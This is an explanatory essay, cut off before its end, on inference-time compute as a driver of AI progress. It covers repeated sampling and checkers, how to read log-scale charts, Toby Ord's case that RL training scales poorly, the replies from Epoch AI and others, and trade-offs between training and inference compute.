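# Inference-time compute as a driver of AI progress: how long it can last and what might replace it

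## What inference-time compute is and what overfitting to a trend means

Inference-time compute, which many research papers call test-time compute, is the computation a trained model uses while it works on a task. A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Each token takes roughly the same amount of computation, so a model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning before it answers uses far more than one that answers immediately. Inference scaling means improving results by using more inference-time compute on each task.

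Until 2024, developers got most of their gains by using more compute for training. In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and much of the visible progress since then has come from systems of this kind. People disagree about how long that can last, partly because they differ over the evidence, and partly because some treat kinds of compute with quite different costs as the same or misread one type of chart.

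### Where the compute goes

AI models use compute in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. In reinforcement learning (RL) training, the model attempts tasks such as maths problems, and each success earns a reward that is used to adjust its parameters, the numbers that make up the model, so that it becomes more likely to repeat what worked. In inference, the finished model carries out tasks for users. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) describes the same stages, except that his middle stage, post-training, also includes training on human feedback.

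A developer pays for pretraining and RL training once per model and can spread that cost over every later query. *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that each query also adds its own inference cost. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules of thumb in its compute budgets. Pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and running the model takes about 2N operations per token.

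Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text. Pretraining costs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and each token it later writes costs about 2 × 10¹¹. Divide one by the other and the size of the model cancels out: inference catches up with pretraining once the model has written three times as many tokens as it read in training, here 30 trillion. At 1,000 tokens an answer, that takes 30 billion answers. At 50,000 tokens an answer, which is what long reasoning can look like, it takes 600 million. (The true cost of long reasoning is a little higher, because each new token costs more as the text before it grows.)

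Spending on inference is already similar in size to spending on training. The research group Epoch AI, working from press reports, estimates Anthropic's 2025 compute bill at about $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for inference. The larger figure covers much more than the training runs that produced named models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists developers' other expenses as experiments, synthetic data, and models that never ship.

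RL training itself involves inference, because the model has to generate each attempt token by token, exactly as it would for a user, before it can learn from it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up SSI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that these long attempts use a lot of compute and each teach the model relatively little. Ord therefore separates inference during training, which is a one-off use of compute, from inference at deployment. He cites reports that OpenAI used many runs of o1 to generate training data for its successor o3, and that xAI used about as much compute on RL as on pretraining for its 2025 model Grok 4.

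Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, compares training to giving an employee more years of education, and inference-time compute to giving the employee more time for each task. For both employees and models, more of one can partly make up for less of the other. A smaller model can make more attempts than a large one on the same inference budget, and Roberts and colleagues found that a developer who plans for repeated attempts should train a smaller model on far more text than under the usual recipe. Their test models all had under a billion parameters, so the exact ratios may not hold for the largest systems.

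### Ways of spending it

The most direct way is a longer chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before its answer. The model reads its own earlier tokens each time it produces a new one, so an intermediate result, once on the page, is available for the next step. A model can also draft an answer, criticise it and revise it. Controlling the length can be surprisingly crude: one method in the survey by Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, cuts the reasoning off at a set budget, or stretches it by inserting the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop. The steps come one after another, so the user waits longer, and an early mistake can carry through everything that follows. (Some experimental designs add computation without adding text, by running the model's internal activations through the same layers several times.)

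Parallel attempts avoid the wait. The system gives the model the same problem many times, and some randomness in how the model picks tokens leads to different solutions. The system can then return the most common final answer or use a checker to choose among the solutions. The checker might be a set of software tests, a program that verifies formal proofs, or another model trained to score solutions. The cost grows in proportion to the number of attempts.

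Search sits between these two. The system scores partial solutions, extends the promising ones and backs out of dead ends, much as a chess program does with moves. This suits planning problems, where the system can judge a solution before finishing it. But it has to store and score all the open branches, and Niu and colleagues note that an unreliable scorer will discard branches that would have worked.

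Finally, inference-time compute can go to agents, which are models run in a loop. An agent reasons, takes an action such as running code, editing a file or searching the web, reads the result, and reasons again. The extra compute gives the model facts it lacks, exact calculation, and outside evidence on whether a step worked, none of which it can get from reasoning alone. A long run may contain hundreds of these rounds, and several agents may share the job. Unless someone saves the results or trains on them, the next run has to make the same discoveries again.

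Real systems combine all of these methods. OpenAI's entry for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, used a reasoning model to write many candidate programs per problem. The system ranked them using public tests, tests the model had written itself, and a learned score, then submitted the best 50. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reports a score of 213 points for this method, against about 156 for 50 programs picked at random. The same model scored 362, above the gold-medal line, when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem and left the selection to the contest's own grader.

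### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and it fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. So the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each independent attempt has a p = 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and with a hundred attempts it is over 99%. In theory, then, a model that fails 95% of the time on a single attempt can nearly always succeed with a hundred times the compute.

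Real results fall short of this for two reasons. One is that problems differ in difficulty, and the formula goes wrong if p is an average over a set of them. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), a small 2024 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had an average solve rate of 27% per attempt on a set of 128 maths questions. At that rate, the formula predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of the set. The model's actual solve rates on each problem imply 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128, however often it tried. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the simple formula gives an upper bound when problems vary in difficulty.

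The other, more important reason is that a right answer among many attempts is useless unless the system can pick it out. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured this selection step separately from coverage, the share of problems on which at least one attempt is right. On maths questions, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from voting or a learned scorer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. By contrast, on software repairs, where a project's own tests could check each attempt, 250 attempts raised the share of repaired faults from 15.9% to 56%.

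Iyengar gives a formula for the success rate with an imperfect checker. Let a be the chance that an attempt is right and the checker accepts it, and let s be the chance that the checker accepts an attempt, right or wrong. If the system returns a random accepted answer, its success rate after k attempts is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k), which approaches a/s as k grows. The table applies both corrections to the 5% example. In the middle column, the model solves half the problems on 10% of attempts and never solves the other half. In the last column, every problem is equally hard, but the checker accepts 5% of wrong answers as well as all the right ones.

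| Attempts | Equal difficulty, perfect checker | Half the problems out of reach, perfect checker | Equal difficulty, checker passes 5% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 33% | 33% |
| 100 | 99% | 50% | 51% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | 50% | 51% |

When wrong attempts outnumber right ones nineteen to one, a checker that catches 95% of errors still lets through about as many wrong answers as right ones. This cuts the final success rate roughly in half compared with a perfect checker.

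Voting also has a limit. With enough attempts, the vote settles on the answer the model gives most often, and if that answer is wrong, more attempts only make it win more reliably. Asking more judges may not help either, since Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one maths benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. Bay and Yearick list three areas where dependable checkers exist: code with a test suite, formal proofs, and questions with a numerical answer key. But a wrong program can still pass an incomplete set of tests. Most other work, such as legal advice or a business plan, has no comparable checker.

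### Reading a chart with a logarithmic compute axis

OpenAI presented o1 with two charts, one for RL training compute and one for inference compute. In both, accuracy rises in a roughly straight line as compute increases. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the compute by the same factor. The two lines have different slopes, which matters to the case that inference scaling is a passing phase.

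A straight line on such a chart means that accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute), so gaining b points of accuracy takes ten times as much compute, wherever on the line the system starts. If b is 10 and 30% accuracy takes 1 unit of compute, then 40% takes 10 units, 50% takes 100, and 80% takes 100,000. The steps from 30% to 40% and from 70% to 80% look identical on the chart, but the first takes 9 extra units and the second takes 90,000.

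Forethought warns that readers take such lines for better progress than they are, partly because readers are more used to charts with a logarithmic vertical axis, where a straight line means exponential growth. When the logarithmic axis is compute, a straight line means that compute is what grows exponentially. Forethought adds that repeated sampling, of the kind Brown and colleagues studied, also gives nearly straight lines between scores of about 20% and 80%, then flattens towards the top into an S-curve because no system can score above 100%. The shape of the o1 chart alone therefore could not show that o1 did better than repeated sampling, and OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis.

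Two systems also need to be compared at equal compute. When OpenAI demonstrated o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that most people find easy, o3's high setting used more than 1,000 times the compute of o1's low setting. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for $3. Those prices are now out of date, but it is still easy to make the mistake of comparing systems at unequal compute. A steeper line, or one that levels off at a higher score, is better evidence of progress. A line that only moves to the left shows a constant saving in compute, which is useful but matters less.

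Pretraining scales in a similar way. It follows a power law, in which cutting the avoidable part of the model's prediction error by a fixed fraction also takes a fixed multiple of compute, and developers still built an industry on it. The developer pays for the extra pretraining compute once, whereas extra inference compute must be paid for on every task. But users can choose to pay for it only on tasks where it is worthwhile. Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times more on a hard maths problem than on an easy question, which a bigger pretrained model does not allow.

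### From prompting to agents

The idea is older than o1. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (January 2022), Wei, Wang and colleagues put eight worked examples into the prompt of PaLM, a large Google model, and asked it to solve a benchmark of school maths problems in the same step-by-step style. PaLM beat every earlier system on the benchmark with no extra training. AlphaCode, an early system for competitive programming, instead made many attempts at each problem, and its results kept improving up to a million attempts per problem.

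OpenAI used RL to make o1's chain of thought more productive, and the model learned to notice mistakes and try another approach. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, compared with 12% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o. Taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised o1's score to 83%, and using a learned scorer to choose among 1,000 attempts raised it to 93%. These scores are now dated too, and even in the o1 announcement OpenAI wrote that two standard maths benchmarks, including the one Wei and colleagues had used, no longer distinguished between the best models.

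By 2026, heavy use of inference-time compute typically involves an agent working on a software project or a research problem. Researchers can compare large numbers of these agents; Iyengar tested his formulas on a pool of 175 coding agents. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

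### Two senses of "overfitted"

A statistical model is overfitted when it matches the quirks of its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. People who say the AI field has overfitted to inference scaling can mean either of two things.

"Overfitting to a trend" may refer to forecasts. Reasoning models have a track record of about two years, and such a short record is compatible with very different futures. *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially (2026)* illustrates this with data from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes in half of its attempts, and extrapolates the trend as an exponential. The paper instead fits an S-curve, h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂), where h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, σ is the logistic function, and γ is the ceiling.

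Well below its ceiling, an S-curve is almost exactly an exponential. Early data points can therefore fit both curves equally well while giving almost no information about γ, the number a forecaster most wants. The paper places recent models on the nearly straight middle stretch of the S-curve, but it acknowledges that a plateau is not certain, and its dataset was too small to hold any points back for testing. The same criticism therefore applies to the S-curve as to the exponential it was meant to replace. Recent models also differ in how much inference compute they use per task. If some of the rise came from increasing that compute from a low base, then extending the line assumes that the compute can keep multiplying.

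Overfitting to a trend can also mean concentrating too much research on the methods that currently produce gains. Inference scaling works best where a machine can check the answer, and RL training likewise needs a reward it can compute. A laboratory that picks its projects by benchmark gains will therefore drift towards maths and code, and towards refinements of the current recipe, even if a different approach would go further in the end. Sutskever complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast that scaling "sucked out all the air in the room" until everyone was doing the same thing. He said companies love the recipe because it turns money into predictable improvement, which research can't guarantee. He has a stake in this view because he raised $3 billion for a company that is trying something else. Concentrating on the current recipe is sensible if it can keep producing gains for a long time.

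Either charge can be true without the other. A forecast could stay accurate for years because so many people are working to keep the trend going, even while better ideas are neglected. Research could also be varied and the forecasts still wrong, because someone fitted a straight line to too few data points. Later data is enough to check a forecast, but it is much harder to show that research effort was misdirected, since the evidence would have to come from research that hardly anyone did.

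## The view that inference scaling is a passing phase

People who call inference scaling a passing phase think the fast gains since o1 came from a one-time catch-up, though they expect models to keep reasoning at length. RL training began with so little compute that developers could multiply it many times over for almost nothing, and the resulting models could make good use of much longer chains of thought. Once RL makes up a large part of the training bill, further increases are no longer cheap. The remaining way to get gains is longer thinking, which somebody has to pay for on every task.

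Ord makes the most detailed case for this view in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025). He uses OpenAI's charts to argue that scaling up RL training compute raises accuracy far less than scaling up inference compute by the same factor.

### Two slopes from the o1 charts

Ord starts with the two o1 charts, which show accuracy on AIME over roughly a hundredfold range of compute. Accuracy rises from about 20% to 80% with more inference-time compute, and from about 33% to 66% with more RL training.

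A hundredfold range contains two tenfold increases, so inference gains 30 points from each and RL gains about 16.5. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, or 15 points. At that rate, climbing from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases, which is 10,000 times the RL compute, where inference needed only 100 times. (At 16.5 points it would be nearer 4,300 times, so 10,000 is a round figure.)

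Because RL's slope is half that of inference, RL has to grow by m² to match the gain from multiplying inference by m. This is manageable for small steps, since ten times the RL is worth about three times the inference, but wildly impractical for large ones.

Ord then checks the slope against later models. A chart from the launch of o3 covers four tenfold increases in RL compute, three during o1's training and one more for o3. Over that range, accuracy on a version of AIME rises from about 26% to 88%, or 15.5 points per tenfold increase, which is very close to his figure. His rule also predicts that o3, with ten times o1's RL training, will match o1 using about a third of the tokens, and OpenAI's charts show roughly that. GPT-5, released in August 2025, matches o3 with about a third of the tokens on two more benchmarks, SWE-bench (software repairs) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science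 questions).

The GPT-5 check is the weakest, because Ord has no figure for the model's RL compute. He can only point out that the result would fit another tenfold increase. New models also tend to benefit from other changes, such as better data. If some of the token savings came from those changes, RL contributed even less than Ord's rule implies.

Ord has broader evidence for the inference slope than for the RL training slope, since his RL training curves all come from one company and one maths contest. He finds about the same inference climb, from 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute, in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on another version of AIME and in several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI. He acknowledges that other combinations of model and benchmark level off early or climb more slowly.

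### Why RL training looked cheap

According to Ord, RL worked so well despite scaling this badly because developers started from a tiny base, so even a large increase added little to total training compute. Suppose that o1's RL training used 1% as much compute as its pretraining. Raising RL tenfold for o3 would then take total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. Getting the same improvement from longer answers would have meant tripling the number of reasoning tokens on every query.

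As RL compute catches up with pretraining compute, each tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by a larger factor. If each uses 1 unit, the total is 2 units. Increasing RL tenfold then raises the total to 11 units, 5.5 times as much. The table repeats this calculation for smaller and larger amounts of RL, with pretraining fixed at 1 unit.

| RL compute before | RL compute after | Total before | Total after | Increase in total |
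|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 100 | 11 | 101 | 9.2 times |

Each row adds the same gain in accuracy if Ord's straight line holds. Based on a launch chart without numbers, he thought xAI had already reached the third row with Grok 4 in July 2025. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

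Money may run short sooner than these operation counts suggest. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that RL training gets 5–20% of a chip's theoretical speed, compared with 15–35% for pretraining, because generating text uses chips less efficiently. At the midpoints of these ranges, an operation costs about twice as much in RL, so RL would overtake pretraining in cost once it used about half as much compute.

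Ord also estimates how much more RL compute it would take to deliver a jump like the ones between GPT generations, each of which used about 100 times the pretraining compute of the one before. Two earlier estimates suggest that matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference. Squaring that gives a million times more RL. By late 2025, on his estimate, developers had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase from Grok 4's level would mean replacing each of xAI's 200,000 chips with five data centres as large as the one that houses them. The million is a rough guess based on other rough guesses, and one of the two earlier estimates comes from programs that play board games. But even if it is a thousand times too high, no developer could afford such a jump soon.

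### One success signal per attempt

Ord had already suggested a reason why RL might scale poorly. His *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information a model receives for each token it processes in training.

In pretraining, the model receives the correct token after each prediction. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each correct token provides at most about 16 bits of information. That amount falls as the model's predictions improve, and Ord puts it at about 3 bits per token for most of the training run.

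In RL training on checkable tasks, the model completes a whole attempt, and the only training signal is whether it succeeded. That result carries at most 1 bit of information, and only when the model had an even chance of success. When the model already succeeds 99% of the time, a result carries about 0.08 bits, so training a fairly reliable model into a very reliable one is slow. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME math problem, so it would get less than 0.0001 bits per token. For agent tasks that take people an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt runs to a million tokens, which would provide at most a millionth of a bit per token. He says RL provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pretraining does, and the gap widens as tasks get longer.

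Ord notes that these numbers are upper limits. A model may not absorb everything that pretraining offers. Developers can give partial credit, which carries more than 1 bit. Some bits are also more useful than others, and knowing whether a proof worked is more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board.

The argument also does not fully explain the slopes. On a logarithmic chart, a fixed handicap, even a millionfold one, would shift the RL line to the right but leave it just as steep. The line would flatten only if the handicap grew during training. It may well grow, because models often learn to write longer attempts as they improve. Suppose the length of an attempt grows in proportion to the number of attempts so far. Total compute then grows with the square of that number, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times as many attempts. If accuracy rises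 with the logarithm of the number of attempts, this alone would halve the slope. In that case, part of the problem is the length of the attempts, which developers can limit.

Ord guesses that scarce information makes models narrower. RL has long produced superhuman specialists, such as DeepMind's Go programs, that could not transfer their skill even to much simpler games. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found similarly narrow gains when they trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems. The models improved on maths tests they had not seen but gained very little on code and science, and the larger ones got worse at logic puzzles. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) report more mixed results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, where the same maths training moved two families of models in opposite directions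 on many other tasks. Both teams trained only on maths, apart from some code in one of Cheng's runs, so a developer with a wider range of tasks might see less narrowing.

### Time to think and intelligence

Ord concludes that inference is the only kind of compute scaling left, since he believes pretraining had already stalled. He describes longer thinking as giving the model more time to solve a problem rather than making it more intelligent. By his own figures, RL does improve a model at a fixed answer length, but he thinks its main legacy may be teaching models to use long answers at all.

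This claim is about compute, so better algorithms or a new kind of scaling could still keep AI progress going. Ord also became slightly less pessimistic within weeks. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the October 2025 essay on which he based the preprint, he allowed for one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold rise in RL, and wrote that "we may have lost" the ability to turn compute into intelligence. By November he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold rise, and had changed "may have lost" to "may be losing".

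### When RL catches up with total training compute

Josh You had made a simpler argument for Epoch AI in May 2025. He said RL compute was growing too fast for the growth to last. OpenAI used ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, which it had released only four months earlier. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. RL is part of that total, so once it becomes a large part, it cannot keep growing faster than the whole. This argument does not depend on RL being inefficient, and he thought the few published RL curves looked much like those for pretraining.

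The timing depends on how far behind RL was, and public information about that was poor. Josh You relied on an estimate that DeepSeek used about 6 × 10²³ operations on RL for R1, or 20% of the compute used to pretrain its base model. He also looked at two models that used far less RL compute relative to pretraining. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used under 1%, and Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used under 0.01%. But their developers had first trained both on reasoning generated by other companies' models, so these figures are weak evidence of how much RL is needed to advance the frontier.

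The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ operations. RL compute would have to grow about 170-fold from R1's level to reach 10²⁶. If it grew tenfold every three to five months while the frontier grew fourfold a year, RL would catch up in roughly 8 to 15 months. You's own estimate was that the slowdown could come within a year or so.

He listed other things that could slow RL sooner, including a shortage of hard problems with checkable answers and the cost of the experiments behind each training run. But he did not think RL was near its limit. He expected large gains from the next few increases in compute, and thought better data and algorithms might keep progress fast even after compute growth slowed. The shortage of problems may also be less serious than it seems, because problems can be reused. Tan and colleagues found no clear loss from using the same maths problems up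 to 25 times, although at 100 times the model began to overfit.

Josh You and Toby Ord agree that the early pace could not last, but they differ on what follows. If extra compute improves models about as much in RL as in pretraining, reasoning models will go on improving at the pace set by ordinary compute growth, which was fast enough to sustain the field's progress for years. By Ord's estimates of how accuracy scales with compute, the same fourfold annual growth adds only about 9 points a year on a benchmark like AIME, and less as accuracy approaches 100%.

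### The reply on the RL data

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is a direct reply to Ord. It accepts much of his argument, including that, for tasks a model can already solve, more inference often looks more cost-effective than more RL, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It objects to the 10,000 figure because Ord read two slopes off a handful of points, on charts with no numbers on their compute axes, without knowing the training details that such slopes often depend on. It also argues that the cost of longer thinking is less persistent than he suggests, because the price of a given level of capability falls quickly.

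OpenAI printed the relative compute on a later version of the o1 charts, which Ord's preprint reproduces. This answers the complaint about the axes and confirms the hundredfold range. The small number of points and the reliance on AIME are still problems.

Epoch AI's better argument is that the slope can change. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when it was such a small part of the cost of training, and developers have probably improved their algorithms and training tasks since then. Epoch AI points to a comparison in which a newer recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm. If the slope doubled, RL would gain 30 points per tenfold increase in compute, the same as inference, and Ord's 10,000 would fall to 100. But the comparison used much less compute than o1 or o3, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its 2024 recipe was as weak as GRPO.

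Ord compares the two kinds of compute on problems where both help, but Epoch AI says RL has also enabled models to do tasks that earlier models could not do with any amount of inference. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of this claim by giving models 1,024 attempts at each problem. On a task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, RL raised the share of problems solved at least once from 34% to 51%. More often, and especially in maths, that share fell even as accuracy on a single attempt rose. RL can therefore help a model solve problems that the original model would miss in a thousand attempts, but it doesn't do so reliably.

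Some industry analysts see RL compute as the main driver of progress. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that increases in it were producing major capability gains. Ord could agree about the past, since easy gains from a low base are part of his explanation. He and his critics disagree about how much capability the next few tenfold increases will add.

### What the published RL curves show

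Epoch AI's comparison appears to come from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, a study led from Meta that used more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They fitted an S-curve to each training run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R is the share of held-out maths problems that the model solves after RL compute C, R₀ is the starting share, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of the longest run predicted the next 50,000 well.

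Going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times the compute. The team's best recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2 in one set of runs, so it needed only four times the compute. RL can evidently be much steeper than the o1 chart suggests. But a steeper curve only reaches its ceiling sooner, and ScaleRL's ceiling was 61%, the highest in the comparison of recipes. Doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in an earlier version of the recipe. Letting the model write longer attempts also raised it, which fits Ord's view that RL improves results through longer thinking. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the RL compute.

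Pretraining seems to affect the slope as well. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on human chess games and then used RL to teach them chess puzzles, which let them vary both stages with little compute. Accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of RL compute, and the line was steeper for models that had seen more games in pretraining. A language model with a billion parameters showed the same pattern on maths. The slope Ord measured may therefore be specific to o1 and o3, and a better-pretrained model could gain more from the same increase in RL, though this helps only if pretraining keeps improving. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models learned more efficiently from RL, but the advantage grew only slowly beyond 32 billion parameters.

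Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) shows accuracy on the training tasks rising linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, with smooth gains on tasks the model had not seen. The chart measures steps rather than compute, so its slope can't be compared with Ord's. Meta also penalised long thinking during training. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its answers again and improved further. This counts against the idea that RL improves models only by making them think longer.

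A straight-line trend early in training is also a poor guide to later results. Cheng and colleagues fitted both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two runs, and the fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on maths and code flattened out as the S-curve predicted.

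These studies support Epoch AI on the slope. The slope varies with the algorithm, the model and the data, so there is no good reason to treat 10,000 as a constant of RL. The studies give Ord more support on diminishing returns, because even the most favourable curves require multiplying compute by the same factor for each equal gain, and some level off.

They also bear on how much RL a developer should want. Using their fitted law, Shen and colleagues calculated that the best share of training compute for RL rises from about 20% to 28% as budgets grow. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), a theoretical study, also gives pretraining the largest share, but finds that RL's share rises at first and then falls. Neither study covers budgets anywhere near those of the leading laboratories, where the best split could be quite different. If RL's share stays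 in the 20% to 28% range, a developer who wants ten times more RL will need nearly ten times more pretraining.

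## The view that inference scaling is a lasting source of capability

Inference-time compute could keep producing gains for a long time even if RL scales as badly as Ord thinks. People who expect this argue that extra inference can substitute for extra training, that agents can use far more inference than a single chain of thought can, and that developers can train the next model on the results.

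### Trading training for inference

This view comes from board games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over a hundred million positions a second during play. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo (2016) examined far fewer because it had learned which moves were worth considering. In *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) use this history to argue that developers should plan training and inference together. They think language models came late to inference scaling because early models' answers were too weak to be worth sampling many times, checking an answer was often as hard as writing one, and users expected an instant reply. As models improve and take on harder work, extra inference becomes more worthwhile.

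Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much inference-time compute additional training compute can replace. Jones trained about 200 versions of AlphaZero, a program that learns games by playing itself, on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. Saved copies then played while searching between 1 and 512 positions per move. On the largest board, ten times as much training compute cut the inference-time compute needed for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the search reached its minimum of one position.

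A search before one move takes very little compute compared with a training run, so Jones was surprised that search could replace training so easily. The likely explanation was that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

In Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson extended Jones's results and added data on other techniques, including repeated sampling. Their estimates depend heavily on the kind of task.

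| Kind of task | Saving in training compute | Increase in inference-time compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | about 10 times | 10 to 100 times |
| Tasks with step-by-step reasoning or separable parts | about 100 times | 100 to 1,000 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking, such as code and formal proofs | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

The first row leaves out tasks that depend on specific facts or very particular skills.

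A millionfold increase in inference compute is feasible for a single answer because answering takes far less compute than training. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train and takes 3 × 10¹¹ to produce one token. A 1,000-token answer therefore takes about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations, and a million times that is still only a thousandth of the training run. That much compute is reasonable for one important problem, but a thousand such problems would take as much as training did. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore expected developers to sell cheap versions of their models widely and keep more powerful, inference-heavy versions for themselves and a few customers.

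They had little confidence in the last row of the table. It relies on extrapolating AlphaCode's results over twice the range of the data, and on an easier maths benchmark, more attempts eventually stopped helping. When AlphaCode could submit only ten of its programs per problem, the possible trade shrank to about 28 times more inference for a tenfold saving in training. In Hex, the trade disappeared as the game-playing programs approached perfect play.

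*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) repeated the exercise with recent models, including reasoning models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, one group of models needed 1.6 million tokens, while a group with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. The paper puts the difference at 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the token counts differ by a factor of only about 14. The ratio in compute is probably lower still, because models with less training compute are usually smaller and use less compute per token. The two groups also contain different models, so anything else that made the second group better is counted as an effect of training compute.

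The rate also varies between tasks. OpenAI released two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, on the same day, and used nine times more compute to train the larger one. Ruiloba Portilla found that each extra token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but that the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, which tests customer-service agents. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks, so inference may be a poor substitute for training on the tasks where a developer would most want one.

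*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar result in a simplified mathematical model. In that model, extra attempts help more than extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of the evidence, supports choosing the balance between training and inference compute task by task, and finds no single rate of substitution between them that holds in every case.

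Inference compute can also substitute for training compute only over a limited range. Ord once gave the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations that uses 10,000 times more inference to match one trained with 10²⁷. That looks optimistic given Ruiloba Portilla's data, in which scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens in every release period. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* likewise describes a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

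But newer models scored higher at the same number of tokens, and on most benchmarks they could use more tokens before their scores stopped improving. This supports a modest version of the view that inference scaling is a lasting source of capability. Inference can't replace training indefinitely, but each better-trained model can benefit from more inference than the one before.

In an early 2025 essay, Epoch AI guessed that spending on training and inference would stay roughly balanced with reasoning models, but acknowledged that it had very little data on them. It based this guess on the fact that developers already had several ways to trade training against inference, and none had made one kind of spending dwarf the other.

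### Planning both budgets together

A developer who knows that users will sample a model many times can train it with that in mind. The usual guide is the Chinchilla rule, from a 2022 DeepMind study, which recommends about 20 tokens of training text per parameter and ignores the cost of running the model. Roberts and colleagues added a term for repeated attempts to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

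L is the average of −log(p), where p is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right, so a lower L is better. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The team fitted the other constants to its data.

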